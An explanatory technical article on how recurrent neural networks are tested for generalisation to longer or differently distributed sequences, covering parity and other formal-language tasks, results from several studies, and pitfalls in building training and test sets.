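# Testing recurrent neural networks beyond their training data: longer sequences, shifted inputs, and what the results show about learned rules

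## Recurrent networks and the two kinds of shift

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. It can process sequences of any length, so a user can train it on short sequences and run it on long ones. This is common practice, as Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues note in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022). It may fail, however, because a network that answers correctly on short sequences may have learned something that works only on sequences like those in its training data, rather than the rule behind them. Researchers check for this by testing the network on longer sequences, or on sequences of the usual length with different content.

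Parity is a convenient task for such tests. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network must report whether the number of ones is odd. The answer is no for 0110 and yes for 0111. The right answer can be computed for a string of any length, and a network reading from left to right needs to remember only one bit.

### One update, applied at every step

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, write a recurrent network as two functions:

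$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that input, and $y_t$ is the output. The network starts from a fixed vector $h_0$. To read the string 101, it computes $h_1 = f(h_0, 1)$, then $h_2 = f(h_1, 0)$, then $h_3 = f(h_2, 1)$, and its answer is $g(h_3)$. The network applies $f$ once per symbol, and the weights in $f$ and $g$ are the same at every step, so the same network can read a string of length 10 or 10,000.

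The hidden state is also the network's only record of earlier input. If two different strings produce the same vector, the network will respond identically to whatever follows them. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which can look back at the whole earlier sequence at each step. A recurrent network has to incorporate each item into its state as it arrives, which favours solutions built from one repeatable step, much like the induction step in a mathematical proof.

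Recurrent networks differ mainly in $f$. The simplest kind, the tanh network, computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

where $W_h$ and $W_x$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a vector of constants, and tanh squashes each entry to a value between −1 and 1. A ReLU network replaces tanh with a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its entries can grow without limit.

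The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 computed afresh at each step:

$$c_t = F_t \odot c_{t-1} + I_t \odot \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b), \qquad h_t = O_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $F_t$ sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $I_t$ how much new material enters, and the output gate $O_t$ how much of the result passes on. Both vectors travel from step to step, so an LSTM's full record of the past is the pair. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) manages with one vector. Its update gate $z_t$ blends the old state with a new candidate, and its reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters that candidate:

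$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tanh(U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + W x_t)$$

All four are state-dependent recurrences: the effect of a small change in $h_{t-1}$ depends on where $h_{t-1}$ already is. Tanh, for example, is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. In an affine recurrence the effect depends on the input alone:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) sorts current architectures by this distinction. Its affine group includes the state space models S4, which applies the same matrix $A$ at every step, and Mamba, whose $A$ varies with the input. It also includes DeltaNet, which can overwrite selected parts of its memory. Linear attention is also affine. *MIRA*, a 2026 paper on recurrent language models, writes the basic form of linear attention as a recurrence in which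 $A$ is the identity matrix, so each step only adds a term to the state.

An affine network can compute parity with a state of just one number. Chung and colleagues describe a construction in which the state starts at 1, each input 1 multiplies it by −1, and each input 0 leaves it unchanged. The sign of the state then gives the parity at any sequence length. Mamba cannot compute parity this way because its multipliers all lie between 0 and 1, so they can shrink a state entry but not flip its sign.

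Some large language models now use affine layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear among the models that interleave recurrent layers with full attention. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) derived that model's recurrent layer from a gated version of DeltaNet. The same layer makes up three of every four attention layers in Moonshot's later model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

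### Length shift and content shift

A random sequence has a length and a content. Ebrahimi and colleagues generate their data in that order, drawing first a length $n$ and then a sequence of $n$ items. The probability of any sequence therefore splits into two factors:

$$P(n, x_1, \ldots, x_n) = P(n)\,P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid n)$$

In a length shift, the test sequences are longer than any in the training data, but the same rule generates their content. A content shift keeps the lengths within the trained range and changes how the content is generated. Suppose a network is trained to compute the parity of strings of up to 10 fair coin flips. Testing it on 100 fair coin flips is a length shift. Testing it on 10 flips of a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten is a content shift.

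The longer test strings must follow the same generating rule as the training strings, because training data of length 10 do not determine how strings of length 100 should look. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) say that length generalisation occurs when the function with the lowest expected error on the trained lengths also keeps its error below a threshold at one chosen longer length. If that function differs appreciably from the true one on even a single string of the longer length, an adversary can make it fail by choosing a test distribution that contains only that string. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) describes a related case in which short sequences use one set of symbols and long sequences use another. The switch can come at any length, so no training length is sufficient.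 Both papers are about transformers, but neither argument depends on the architecture. In both cases length and content change together, so a failure could not be attributed to length.

There can be more than one reasonable way to extend a training distribution to longer strings. Suppose each training string is 10 fair coin flips, with five ones on average. At length 100, the experimenter can keep the coin fair, which gives about fifty ones, or keep the number of ones near five, which makes them sparse. With the fair coin, the first ten symbols of a long string have exactly the same distribution as a training string, so anything new to the network comes later. With sparse ones, even the first ten symbols usually contain fewer ones than a training string.

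Content shifts also come in a mild and a severe form. In the mild form, training could have produced every test input, but some inputs that were rare in training are more common in the test. Suppose the training strings come from a coin that lands on 1 one time in ten, and the test strings come from a fair coin. A string of ten ones then has a probability of one in ten billion among training strings of length 10 and about one in a thousand among test strings, which is nearly ten million times higher. In the severe form, the test includes strings that the training generator cannot produce. If the generator never puts two ones side by side, for example, it can produce only 144 of the 1,024 strings of length 10, and the other 880 have probability zero. The two forms are harder to distinguish in a finite training set, since a hundred thousand strings of length 10 from the biased coin would almost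 certainly not include ten ones in a row.

### Why the usual guarantees do not apply

The normal way to check a trained network is an in-distribution test, which uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. According to statistical learning theory, a low error on enough of these examples implies a low expected error on further examples, provided they come from the same source. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) points out that testing on longer sequences violates this condition. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on lengths up to 16. An input of length 100 could not have been drawn from the training distribution, so the theory's guarantee does not cover it.

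A mild content shift can be just as damaging. A network trained on strings from the biased coin could answer every string of length 10 correctly except those with five or more ones, which it always gets wrong. Such strings make up about 0.16 percent of the training distribution at that length, so the network would score above 99.8 percent on an in-distribution test. Under a fair coin they make up 62 percent, so its accuracy would fall to about 38 percent.

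Theorists have tried to extend the guarantees to shifted data. One approach uses the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is in testing than in training. The largest ratio limits how much the error can grow, but a ratio of nearly ten million makes that limit too loose to be useful. Where training gives an input no probability at all, the ratio has no finite value, and *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) notes that such an analysis makes generalisation from training data alone look impossible. The paper argues that this conclusion can be too pessimistic when the two distributions have some deeper relation. For parity they do, since the same two-state rule labels every string, but the training data cannot prove that a network has learned that rule.

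Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, identify a flaw in another family of bounds. These bounds limit the test error to the sum of the training error, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average disagreement between the training labels and the test labels. Inputs that never occur in training have no training labels, so the last term can take any value and cannot be estimated from any sample. Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing test inputs with nearby training inputs, and their bound relies on the network being smooth, so that similar inputs get similar outputs. This bound is also uninformative for parity. Changing one symbol always reverses the answer, and a string of length 11 is at least one edit away from every string of length 10. For a network that computes parity correctly on the training strings, the bound on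 its error at length 11 is therefore no lower than the worst possible error.

### Parity as an automaton and as a table

A finite automaton is a machine that moves between finitely many states as it reads symbols. It is defined by a set of states, an alphabet, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises, meaning that it accepts exactly those strings. Delétang and colleagues place these languages at the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the memory needed to recognise them. Palindromes are not regular, because checking one requires remembering its first half, which can be arbitrarily long.

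The strings with an odd number of ones form a regular language, which a machine with just two states, Even and Odd, can recognize. The machine starts in Even, and Odd is the accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it. Parity networks often have to report the current state after each symbol, which is the smallest example of state tracking.

A tree that stores the answer for every string can fit the training data as well as the two-state automaton does. Its root stands for the empty string, and each node has one branch for a 0 and one for a 1. Down to depth 10, the tree has 2,047 nodes, one for each string of length 0 to 10, with 1,024 of them at the deepest level. If each node holds the correct answer for its string, the tree and the automaton agree on every possible string up to length 10, so no test at the trained lengths can distinguish them.

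The two-state machine and the tree first differ at length 11. The two-state machine takes one more step of the same kind. The tree has no branches left, but a recurrent network that stores it must still compute some next state, because $f$ gives a value for any input. If the network returns to the root from every bottom node, it answers "even" to all 2,048 strings of length 11 and is right on exactly half of them, the same as chance. Each of those strings could receive either answer, so $2^{2048}$ labellings of these strings agree with all the training data, and only one of them is parity.

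To choose the right rule among those that fit the data, a learner needs a preference that the data do not contain. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study an idealised learner that always chooses the automaton with the fewest states among those that fit. If the true automaton has $c$ states, this learner needs to see all strings only up to length $2c - 2$. For parity that is length 2, or seven strings in total. The tree with its branches returning to the root is also a finite automaton, but it has 2,047 states, so this learner would never choose it. Chen and colleagues also prove that every learner needs some information of this kind, because if two candidate rules agree on every training length, a learner that guesses one is wrong whenever the other is true. Ordinary training by gradient descent does not count states, so the $2c - 2$ result cannot be carried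 over to it.

The gap also occurs outside trees. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues construct a linear recurrent network for a task in which the correct output is a fixed multiple of the latest input. The network has $d$ hidden units arranged in a ring, and each input moves one place around the ring at every step. The output is correct for the first $d$ steps. At step $d + 1$, the first input returns to its starting position and is wrongly added to the output, an error that no amount of data at lengths up to $d$ would reveal.

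A table solution, like the tree, is a network that has stored separate answers for its training sequences. A rule solution, like the two-state machine, is a network whose hidden state implements a procedure that is correct at every length. A shortcut is a procedure that is right on the training distribution and wrong outside it. Suppose every training string contains at most one 1. A network could then output whether a 1 has appeared. It would still be right at length 1,000 if the strings kept to that pattern, but it would fail on the two-symbol string 11. A content test would therefore reveal this shortcut, while a length test would not. The full table has the opposite weakness, since it stays correct under any change of content up to length 10 but fails at length 11.

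Many real networks lie between the extremes. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on all strings up to length 10 and extracted an automaton from its hidden states. The automaton had far more than two states, left over from a tree whose branches had only partly merged during training. Many of these states were duplicates, and merging them left exactly two, Even and Odd. Judged by its behaviour, this network is a rule solution, even though its internal states are redundant. Other networks only approximate the rule. Some of the affine networks that Chung and colleagues trained on parity at lengths up to 60 stayed accurate for a few hundred steps and then failed, so they would have passed a test at length 100.

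## Choosing a task whose answer is known at every length

A network that is accurate at length 100 may fail at length 400, so a tester needs correct answers for strings far longer than those in the training data. Ordinary text does not supply them. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) point out in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* that it is hard even to define which natural-language sequences lie outside the training distribution. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, so a short program can generate a string of any length and compute the correct label to check the network's answer against.

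Products of permutations have the same advantage. A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of objects, and the task is to read a sequence of permutations and report their combined effect. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, moves the ball to position 3. Parity is the smallest case, with only two objects. Each 1 in the input swaps them, and each 0 leaves them in place. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any state-tracking problem in a broad class can be converted into a permutation task with five or more objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) cites tracking chess moves and evaluating code as examples of problems with the same structure.

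### A ladder of tasks

The Chomsky hierarchy gives testers a way to make tasks harder in steps, by increasing the memory that a correct solution needs.

Regular tasks need a fixed number of states, however long the input is. On the string 01101, the parity machine passes through Even, Odd, Even, Even and Odd. Modular counting needs a few more states. The Cycle Navigation task of Delétang and colleagues needs five, one for each position on a ring. A walker starts at position 0, and the symbol 0 means stay, 1 means step forward and 2 means step back. The string 010211 therefore takes the walker through positions 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2.

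Counting tasks need a number that can grow without limit. To check brackets of one type, a machine adds one to a counter for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. The string (()()) gives 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. It is balanced because the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. No finite automaton can check every string correctly, but one with 22 states can check every string up to length 40. It needs one state for each depth from 0 to 20 and one for rejected strings. It first makes a mistake at length 42, where the only string it gets wrong is 21 opening brackets followed by 21 closing ones. Even at length 100, a random balanced string typically reaches a depth of only about 11, so a tester has to include deeply nested strings on purpose to expose this automaton's limit.

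Reversal needs a stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. Given aabba, the machine must output abbaa. It pushes each symbol onto the stack as it reads, then removes them one at a time, which returns them in reverse order. A counter would not be enough, because one that moves by at most one per step can reach only 81 values in 40 steps, while there are about a trillion binary strings of length 40, each with a different reversal.

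Duplication requires more than a single stack. Given abaab, the machine must output abaababaab. The output begins with the first symbol of the input, which is at the bottom of the stack. A machine with a tape can return to the start and read the string again in order.

### Two explanations for a failure

When a network fails on one of these tasks, either no setting of its weights represents the rule or training did not find one that does. Theoretical results on what an architecture can represent sometimes settle which. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) recounts the classic result that a recurrent network with unlimited numerical precision can simulate any computer program. Real hardware stores each number with finitely many digits. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that, with this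 limit and one update per symbol, tanh networks and GRUs can do no more than a finite automaton, whereas LSTMs and ReLU networks can also count. A tanh network should therefore fail on brackets of unlimited depth, however well it is trained. It can represent parity, so if it fails on that task, the cause is training.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, demonstrated the second explanation for an LSTM. The task was to recognise strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, such as aaabbb. They set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it counted up and then down, and it was correct for every *n* up to 1,500. They also trained LSTMs on 950 strings with *n* up to 21. The best trained network first failed at *n* = 73.

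More training might not have closed this gap. Lan, Chemla and Katzir found that the hand-built solution was not a minimum of the training loss, even with the usual penalties on large weights, and that some less accurate networks had a lower loss. The hand-built network became an optimum when they replaced those penalties with the number of bits needed to write down the weights. Gradient descent cannot easily minimise this number because it jumps as the weights change. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used an evolutionary search instead. They obtained networks small enough to analyse and proved that these networks answer correctly for inputs of any length on this task and several others.

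### The 2022 study of 15 tasks

Delétang and colleagues ran the largest early study to use the hierarchy in this way, training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. More than half were transformers. In the main experiment, they trained 450 simple RNNs and 450 LSTMs, using three learning rates and ten random seeds for each task.

They also gave recurrent networks extra memory. The Stack-RNN has a stack, and at each step the network applies a blend of pushing, popping and doing nothing. The Tape-RNN has a tape that it can write to and move along. It can also jump by exactly the length of the input, which is convenient for tasks such as duplication.

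For each training batch, the researchers drew a length between 1 and 40 and generated new strings of that length. They trained for a million steps and tested on lengths 41 to 500. Each network read the whole input, then produced its output while reading a run of blank symbols. The score was the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, and the researchers counted 90 percent or more as success. Guessing gives 50 percent on tasks with two output symbols and 20 percent on those with five. The table shows each architecture's best score across seeds and settings.

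| Task | Level | Simple RNN | LSTM | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Even Pairs, Cycle Navigation, arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry out push and pop commands | Stack | 56.0 | 59.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 with brackets | Stack | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Solve an equation modulo 5 | Stack | 51.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
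| Duplicate a string | Beyond a stack | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Fill a gap in a doubled string | Beyond a stack | 52.3 | 54.3 | 55.2 | 100 |
| Output odd positions, then even ones | Beyond a stack | 51.0 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 100 |
| Binary addition | Beyond a stack | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | Beyond a stack | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Binary square root | Beyond a stack | 54.3 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.8 |
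| Sort symbols from a set of five | Beyond a stack | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Most of the results follow the hierarchy. The simple RNN succeeded only on the regular tasks, the Stack-RNN also succeeded on three of the four stack tasks, and the Tape-RNN also succeeded on four tasks that require more than a stack.

The exceptions have plausible explanations. Sorting ranks above the stack level, but the LSTM could do it because sorting sequences made from five symbols requires only five counters. Counting can solve tasks at several levels of the hierarchy, so a task's level alone does not predict how well an LSTM will do. Solving an equation requires testing every possible value of the unknown at once, since the right-hand side arrives only at the end. Multiplication takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, and these networks perform only a few steps per symbol.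 Transformers fit the hierarchy worst, scoring at best 52 percent on parity but 92 percent on sorting.

The best of many runs shows whether an architecture can learn a task at all, but little about how often it will. The LSTM's best score on sorting was 99.3 percent, but its average over seeds was 79.4 percent. On binary addition, the Tape-RNN's best score was 100 percent and its average was 74.3 percent. Even on parity, the simple RNN averaged 95.5 percent, so at least one seed must have done much worse than the best. Partly correct outputs also count toward the score, so a network that scores 99 percent on outputs of 400 symbols makes an average of four mistakes per output.

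Delétang and colleagues looked for evidence of learned rules inside some of the networks. In an RNN trained on parity, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of current parity and latest symbol. These clusters correspond to the states of a finite automaton, although parity needs only two. Training length also mattered, since Stack-RNNs that had learned reversal only on strings shorter than 10 symbols failed on longer ones. The researchers suspect that these networks had stored a lookup table. Because the researchers did not extract complete automata, they state that their tests cannot establish correctness at every length. They add that a failed run does not show that no suitable weights exist.

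### What later tests confirmed and corrected

Later work supports the broad ordering but not the uniformly perfect scores on regular tasks. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another. Butoi and colleagues instead trained simple RNNs, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, again with training lengths up to 40 and test lengths up to 500. The only non-regular language that any network solved perfectly was Majority, the set of binary strings with more ones than zeros, which requires counting.

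Butoi and colleagues also measured typical and best performance separately. To measure typical performance, they averaged ten runs and used strings no longer than 40 to decide when to stop training. To measure best performance, they took the best of 40 runs and used strings up to length 80 to decide when to stop. The simple RNN averaged 71 percent on parity and 60 percent on Even Pairs, but its best run on each task reached 100 percent. On Cycle Navigation, no run of any architecture exceeded 93 percent. In this version of the task, the string includes a proposed final position, and the networks often accepted well-formed strings in which that position was wrong.

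In their 2026 paper, Pert and colleagues repeated the four regular tasks with the original training and test lengths, three seeds and a different training procedure. The simple RNN was perfect on three of them. On the fourth, Even Pairs, it scored 82, 86 and 63 percent with the three seeds. The LSTM averaged only 60 percent on Cycle Navigation. Each was perfect at the trained lengths. Both architectures had reached 100 percent on these tasks in 2022 with hidden states of the same size, so they can represent solutions that work up to length 500. The lower scores could be due to any of the changes in the new procedure, which used a different optimiser, a penalty on large weights and, for these two tasks, a tenth as many training steps.

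The simple RNN may do poorly on Even Pairs because it has to preserve old information. The task is to decide whether the pairs 01 and 10 together occur an even number of times, which is true exactly when the first and last symbols match, so the network must remember the first symbol through the whole string. When Pert and colleagues tested recall of the first symbol alone, the simple RNN averaged 82 percent on long binary strings and the LSTM averaged 100 percent. The simple RNN was perfect on Parity, which needs no more memory than this but has a state that keeps changing as new symbols arrive.

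Training on longer strings eventually helped, though not steadily. On brackets nested up to 12 deep, which form a regular language because the depth is limited, the simple RNN averaged 93 percent after training on lengths up to 40, 87 percent with lengths up to 60 or 100, and above 99 percent with lengths up to 150. Training for more steps could also hurt. Gated DeltaNet, an affine network, often extrapolated well partway through training and then lost the ability. It finished at 53 percent on long parity strings, though it had scored perfectly at the trained lengths.

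### Two networks that failed after length 300

In an earlier study, *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) took their tasks from software verification. Engineers in this field check whether a system such as a lift controller obeys its specification however long it runs. The specification describes a set of infinite strings, which is called an omega-regular language if a suitable finite automaton can recognise it. The automaton accepts an infinite string if it returns to an accepting state infinitely often.

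A network cannot read an infinite string, so the researchers used infinite strings that eventually repeat and wrote each one as its opening part, a dollar sign and the repeating part. Suppose the rule is that every request (r) must eventually be followed by a grant (g), with idle steps (i) allowed. The string rg$i means a request, a grant and then idling forever, which obeys the rule. The string rg$ri breaks it, because requests keep arriving after the only grant. A program can label either string by running the automaton on the opening part and then checking which states it visits as the rest repeats. The finite strings that represent rule-obeying sequences form a regular language, so a simple RNN can in principle recognise them.

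The study covered 27 tasks based on specifications for lifts, traffic lights and arbiters, which decide who may use a shared resource. The automata for these tasks had 3 to 105 states. The researchers trained one simple RNN per task on strings of length 2 to 64 and tested it on 512 strings at every length up to 512. On the longer strings, 23 networks scored above 99.9 percent and two averaged 99.8 percent. The other two scored 81.5 and 76.8 percent, although both were perfect at the trained lengths. The number of states did not predict success.

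The two low averages came from sudden failures. Both networks stayed perfect well beyond the training length, then one began to fail at about length 300 and the other at about 345, and both fell to 50 percent, which is chance. Both would have passed a test at only length 256, four times the training length, yet a test at only length 512 would have suggested that they had learned nothing that carried over to longer strings. Telling a sudden failure from a steady error rate requires a plot of accuracy against length, because the average over all the longer strings can be the same for both. A network that is perfect up to length 344 and guesses from then on scores about 81 percent, as does one that gets about one string in five wrong at every length.

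The result also depended on when training stopped. The researchers checked accuracy at length 512 throughout training. One of the two networks reached 100 percent and later fell to chance, while the other swung repeatedly between 100 percent and chance. Each network therefore had weights at some point that classified the sampled strings at length 512 correctly, so the failures were probably due to training and not to a limit of the architecture. The cause may be that both automata contain an accepting state they can never leave, so the network has to remember for the rest of the string that it has reached that state. The researchers suggest this explanation but have not tested it.

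Each task was run with only one random seed. With another seed, training might have succeeded on the two failed tasks or failed on some of the other 25. In the 2026 experiments on Even Pairs, changing only the seed moved the simple RNN's score by more than 20 percentage points. The tests also stopped before length 600, so a network that began to fail at that length would still have had a perfect score.

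## Building the training, validation and test sets

The way an experimenter samples strings can make a network look better or worse at long lengths than it is. A flaw shared by the training and test strings can hide a failure to extrapolate, and a difference between them other than length can itself lower accuracy.

### Drawing strings of a given length

If every binary string up to length 40 were equally likely, half would have length 40 and only about one in a thousand would have length 30 or less. Experimenters therefore usually choose a length, with each length equally likely, and then choose a string of that length.

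Generating valid strings one letter at a time can produce a skewed sample. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of strings over 64 letters that must contain "aa" somewhere. Suppose a generator writes strings of length 20, choosing each letter uniformly among those that still allow a valid string. It can choose any of the first 18 letters freely, because two a's can still follow. The chance of "aa" at any given pair of adjacent positions is only 1 in 4,096, so about 99.6 percent of strings reach letter 19 without containing "aa", and the generator then has to write a's. In about 98 percent of its strings, "aa" first appears in the last two positions.

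The remedy is to weight each choice by the number of valid strings it leads to. Let $N(u, k)$ be the number of ways to complete the opening $u$ with $k$ more letters so that the whole string is valid. The generator then picks the next letter $\sigma$ with probability

$$P(\sigma \mid u) = \frac{N(u\sigma, k-1)}{N(u, k)}$$

The product of these fractions over the whole string is one over the total number of valid strings, so every valid string is equally likely. In the example, the first letter is now an a about 7 percent of the time instead of 1.6 percent, and after an initial a the second letter is an a about 80 percent of the time. The first "aa" is about equally likely to fall at each of the 19 possible places.

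A network trained on strings from the letter-by-letter generator could learn the shortcut of accepting any string that ends in "aa". With equal numbers of valid and invalid strings, this shortcut scores about 99 percent at length 20. It scores about the same at length 50 if the test strings come from the same generator, so that test would not reveal the shortcut. If all valid strings of length 50 are equally likely, the score falls to about 51 percent. Most of this drop comes from the change of generator, since the shortcut scores only 53 percent at length 20 when all valid strings are equally likely. An experimenter who changed the generator and the length together might wrongly attribute the drop to length.

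In a third method, Butoi and colleagues start with equal probabilities for the choices at each state of an automaton, then adjust them so that every string is valid and has exactly the chosen length. Strings are not equally likely under this method, but the first "aa" would be only about 1.3 times as likely to appear at the last possible position as at the first.

Researchers can also mismatch the generators on purpose. For their bracket tasks, Pert and colleagues added random noise to the probability of closing a bracket, and made closing less likely at greater depths, to give the training strings more variety. They made neither change when generating strings longer than those in training. Their bracket scores therefore reflect both a length shift and a small content shift.

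### Invalid strings, class balance and duplicates

Invalid strings need as much care as valid ones. The language that Butoi and colleagues call Repeat 01 contains only 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. A network that checked only the first ten symbols would correctly reject 99.9 percent of longer random binary strings. To keep such a network from scoring well, Butoi and colleagues made half of their invalid strings by editing valid ones, usually with only a few insertions, deletions or replacements. In a string of length 500, a single replaced symbol falls outside the first ten positions 98 percent of the time, and the network would then wrongly accept the string.

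A network can also score high on a task it has not learned if the invalid strings are easy to reject. The simple RNN and LSTM both reached 92 percent on binary addition. Butoi and colleagues examined the worst errors and found that these networks were accepting well-formed sums with wrong answers. The networks could therefore have reached much of that score by checking only the format.

The classes have to be balanced at each length, not just overall. Balanced brackets always have even length, so every string of odd length is invalid. If a test covers odd and even lengths equally but balances the classes only at even lengths, a network that rejects everything scores 75 percent. This probably explains some results from Pert and colleagues, whose Gated DeltaNet scored between 74 and 76 percent on brackets nested up to 6, 8 and 12 deep. It also scored 75 percent on the language of strings with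 an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which has no odd-length strings either. These scores would look like partial success if compared with a chance level of 50 percent.

Duplicates between the training and test sets can inflate the in-distribution score, though they cannot affect the score on strings longer than any in training. Suppose a training set contains 250 random binary strings of each length up to 40. It will include nearly every string of length 6, about a fifth of those of length 10 and almost none of those of length 20. A network that had only memorized its training examples would do well on short test strings and no better than chance on most strings near length 40. If its scores were averaged over all lengths up to 40, accuracy would seem to fall at length 41, although the network had already failed at length 20.

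Van der Poel and colleagues allowed repeats within the training set, but they removed every training string from the validation set and every training or validation string from the test sets. Keeping the sets separate in this way is impossible at very short lengths, where a training set can contain every possible string. Their shortest strings have length 20, partly because some of their languages have very few valid or invalid strings at shorter lengths.

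### Longer training strings

Pert and colleagues tested whether longer training strings help, using brackets of one type with a limited nesting depth. Their own network, a log-depth recurrent unit, combines neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one vector remains. It uses the same weights in every round, and a string of eight symbols takes three rounds.

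With brackets nested up to 6 deep, this network averaged 98.5 percent at lengths 41 to 500 after training on lengths up to 40. When the training lengths went up to 60 or more, it scored 100 percent on all longer lengths up to 500. At a depth of 12, its average rose from 96.0 to 99.9 percent once training reached length 100. At a depth of 8, however, the average fell from 98.1 to 96.7 percent when the maximum training length rose from 40 to 60, then reached 100 percent at 100.

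The simple RNN also improved at a depth of 6, from 97.1 to 99.5 and then 100 percent. Its temporary decline at a depth of 12 came almost entirely from one seed, which fell from 96.9 to 81.8 percent when the maximum training length rose from 40 to 60.

Each test set began just above the maximum training length, so raising that maximum also removed the shortest strings from the test set. This is unlikely to explain the gains, because accuracy usually falls with length and the remaining strings should be harder. Training on longer strings also reduces how far the network has to extrapolate, since length 500 is 12.5 times a maximum training length of 40 but only 3.3 times a maximum of 150.

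The table gives the scores of three recurrent baselines and the log-depth network after training on lengths up to 40. Each score is an average over three seeds and lengths 41 to 500.

| Task | Simple RNN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Log-depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets up to 4 deep | 95.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Brackets up to 6 deep | 97.1 | 98.4 | 75.6 | 98.5 |
| Brackets up to 8 deep | 99.2 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 98.1 |
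| Brackets up to 12 deep | 92.7 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 96.0 |
| Even numbers of zeros and of ones | 100 | 100 | 75.1 | 100 |
| Recall the first two symbols (alphabet of two) | 65.4 | 100 | 22.0 | 100 |
| Recall the first four symbols (alphabet of four) | 85.0 | 97.3 | 69.4 | 100 |

Pert and colleagues explain the gains by proposing that short strings leave out some of the combinations a network has to learn. Two pieces of a bracket string belong to the same class if they have the same effect on the current depth from every starting depth. For example, the effect of four opening brackets in a row is to raise the depth by four, or to make the string invalid if this would take it past the limit. A network that works by joining pieces has to learn the result of joining each pair of classes.

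Pert and colleagues counted how often each pair of classes occurred in strings for the depth-6 task. Many pairs were rare at lengths 10 to 40 but more common at lengths 480 to 500. This difference could explain the jump from 98.5 to 100 percent, but longer training strings also change other things, including the number of rounds the network performs. An experimenter could test this by training on strings no longer than 40 that contain the rare pairs more often. If that also gave 100 percent, the cause would be the rarity of those pairs rather than the length of the strings.

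### Choosing a model by its score on longer strings

A validation set is a separate sample that the experimenter uses to make decisions during training, such as when to stop and which saved version of the network to keep. Butoi and colleagues varied the lengths of the sequences in this set as part of their experiment.

In their networks, a final layer turns the last hidden state into a probability that the string belongs to the language, and training penalises a low probability on the correct answer. Each string has only one label, which gives the network little information to learn from. The researchers therefore tried two extra training tasks on the valid strings, predicting the next symbol and listing every symbol that could legally come next. Listing the legal symbols was crucial for the simple RNN on Even Pairs, while predicting the next symbol hurt the LSTM on parity. Neither task helped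 consistently, and training on the labels alone most often worked best.

For each language, every network trained on the same 10,000 strings and used one of two validation sets of 1,000 strings each, a short set with strings up to length 40 and a long set with strings up to length 80. The researchers used the validation score to adjust the learning rate, decide when to stop training and choose which version of the network to keep. They used the short set to learn which solution an architecture tends to find without guidance about longer strings, and the long set to learn whether it can reach a correct solution at all.

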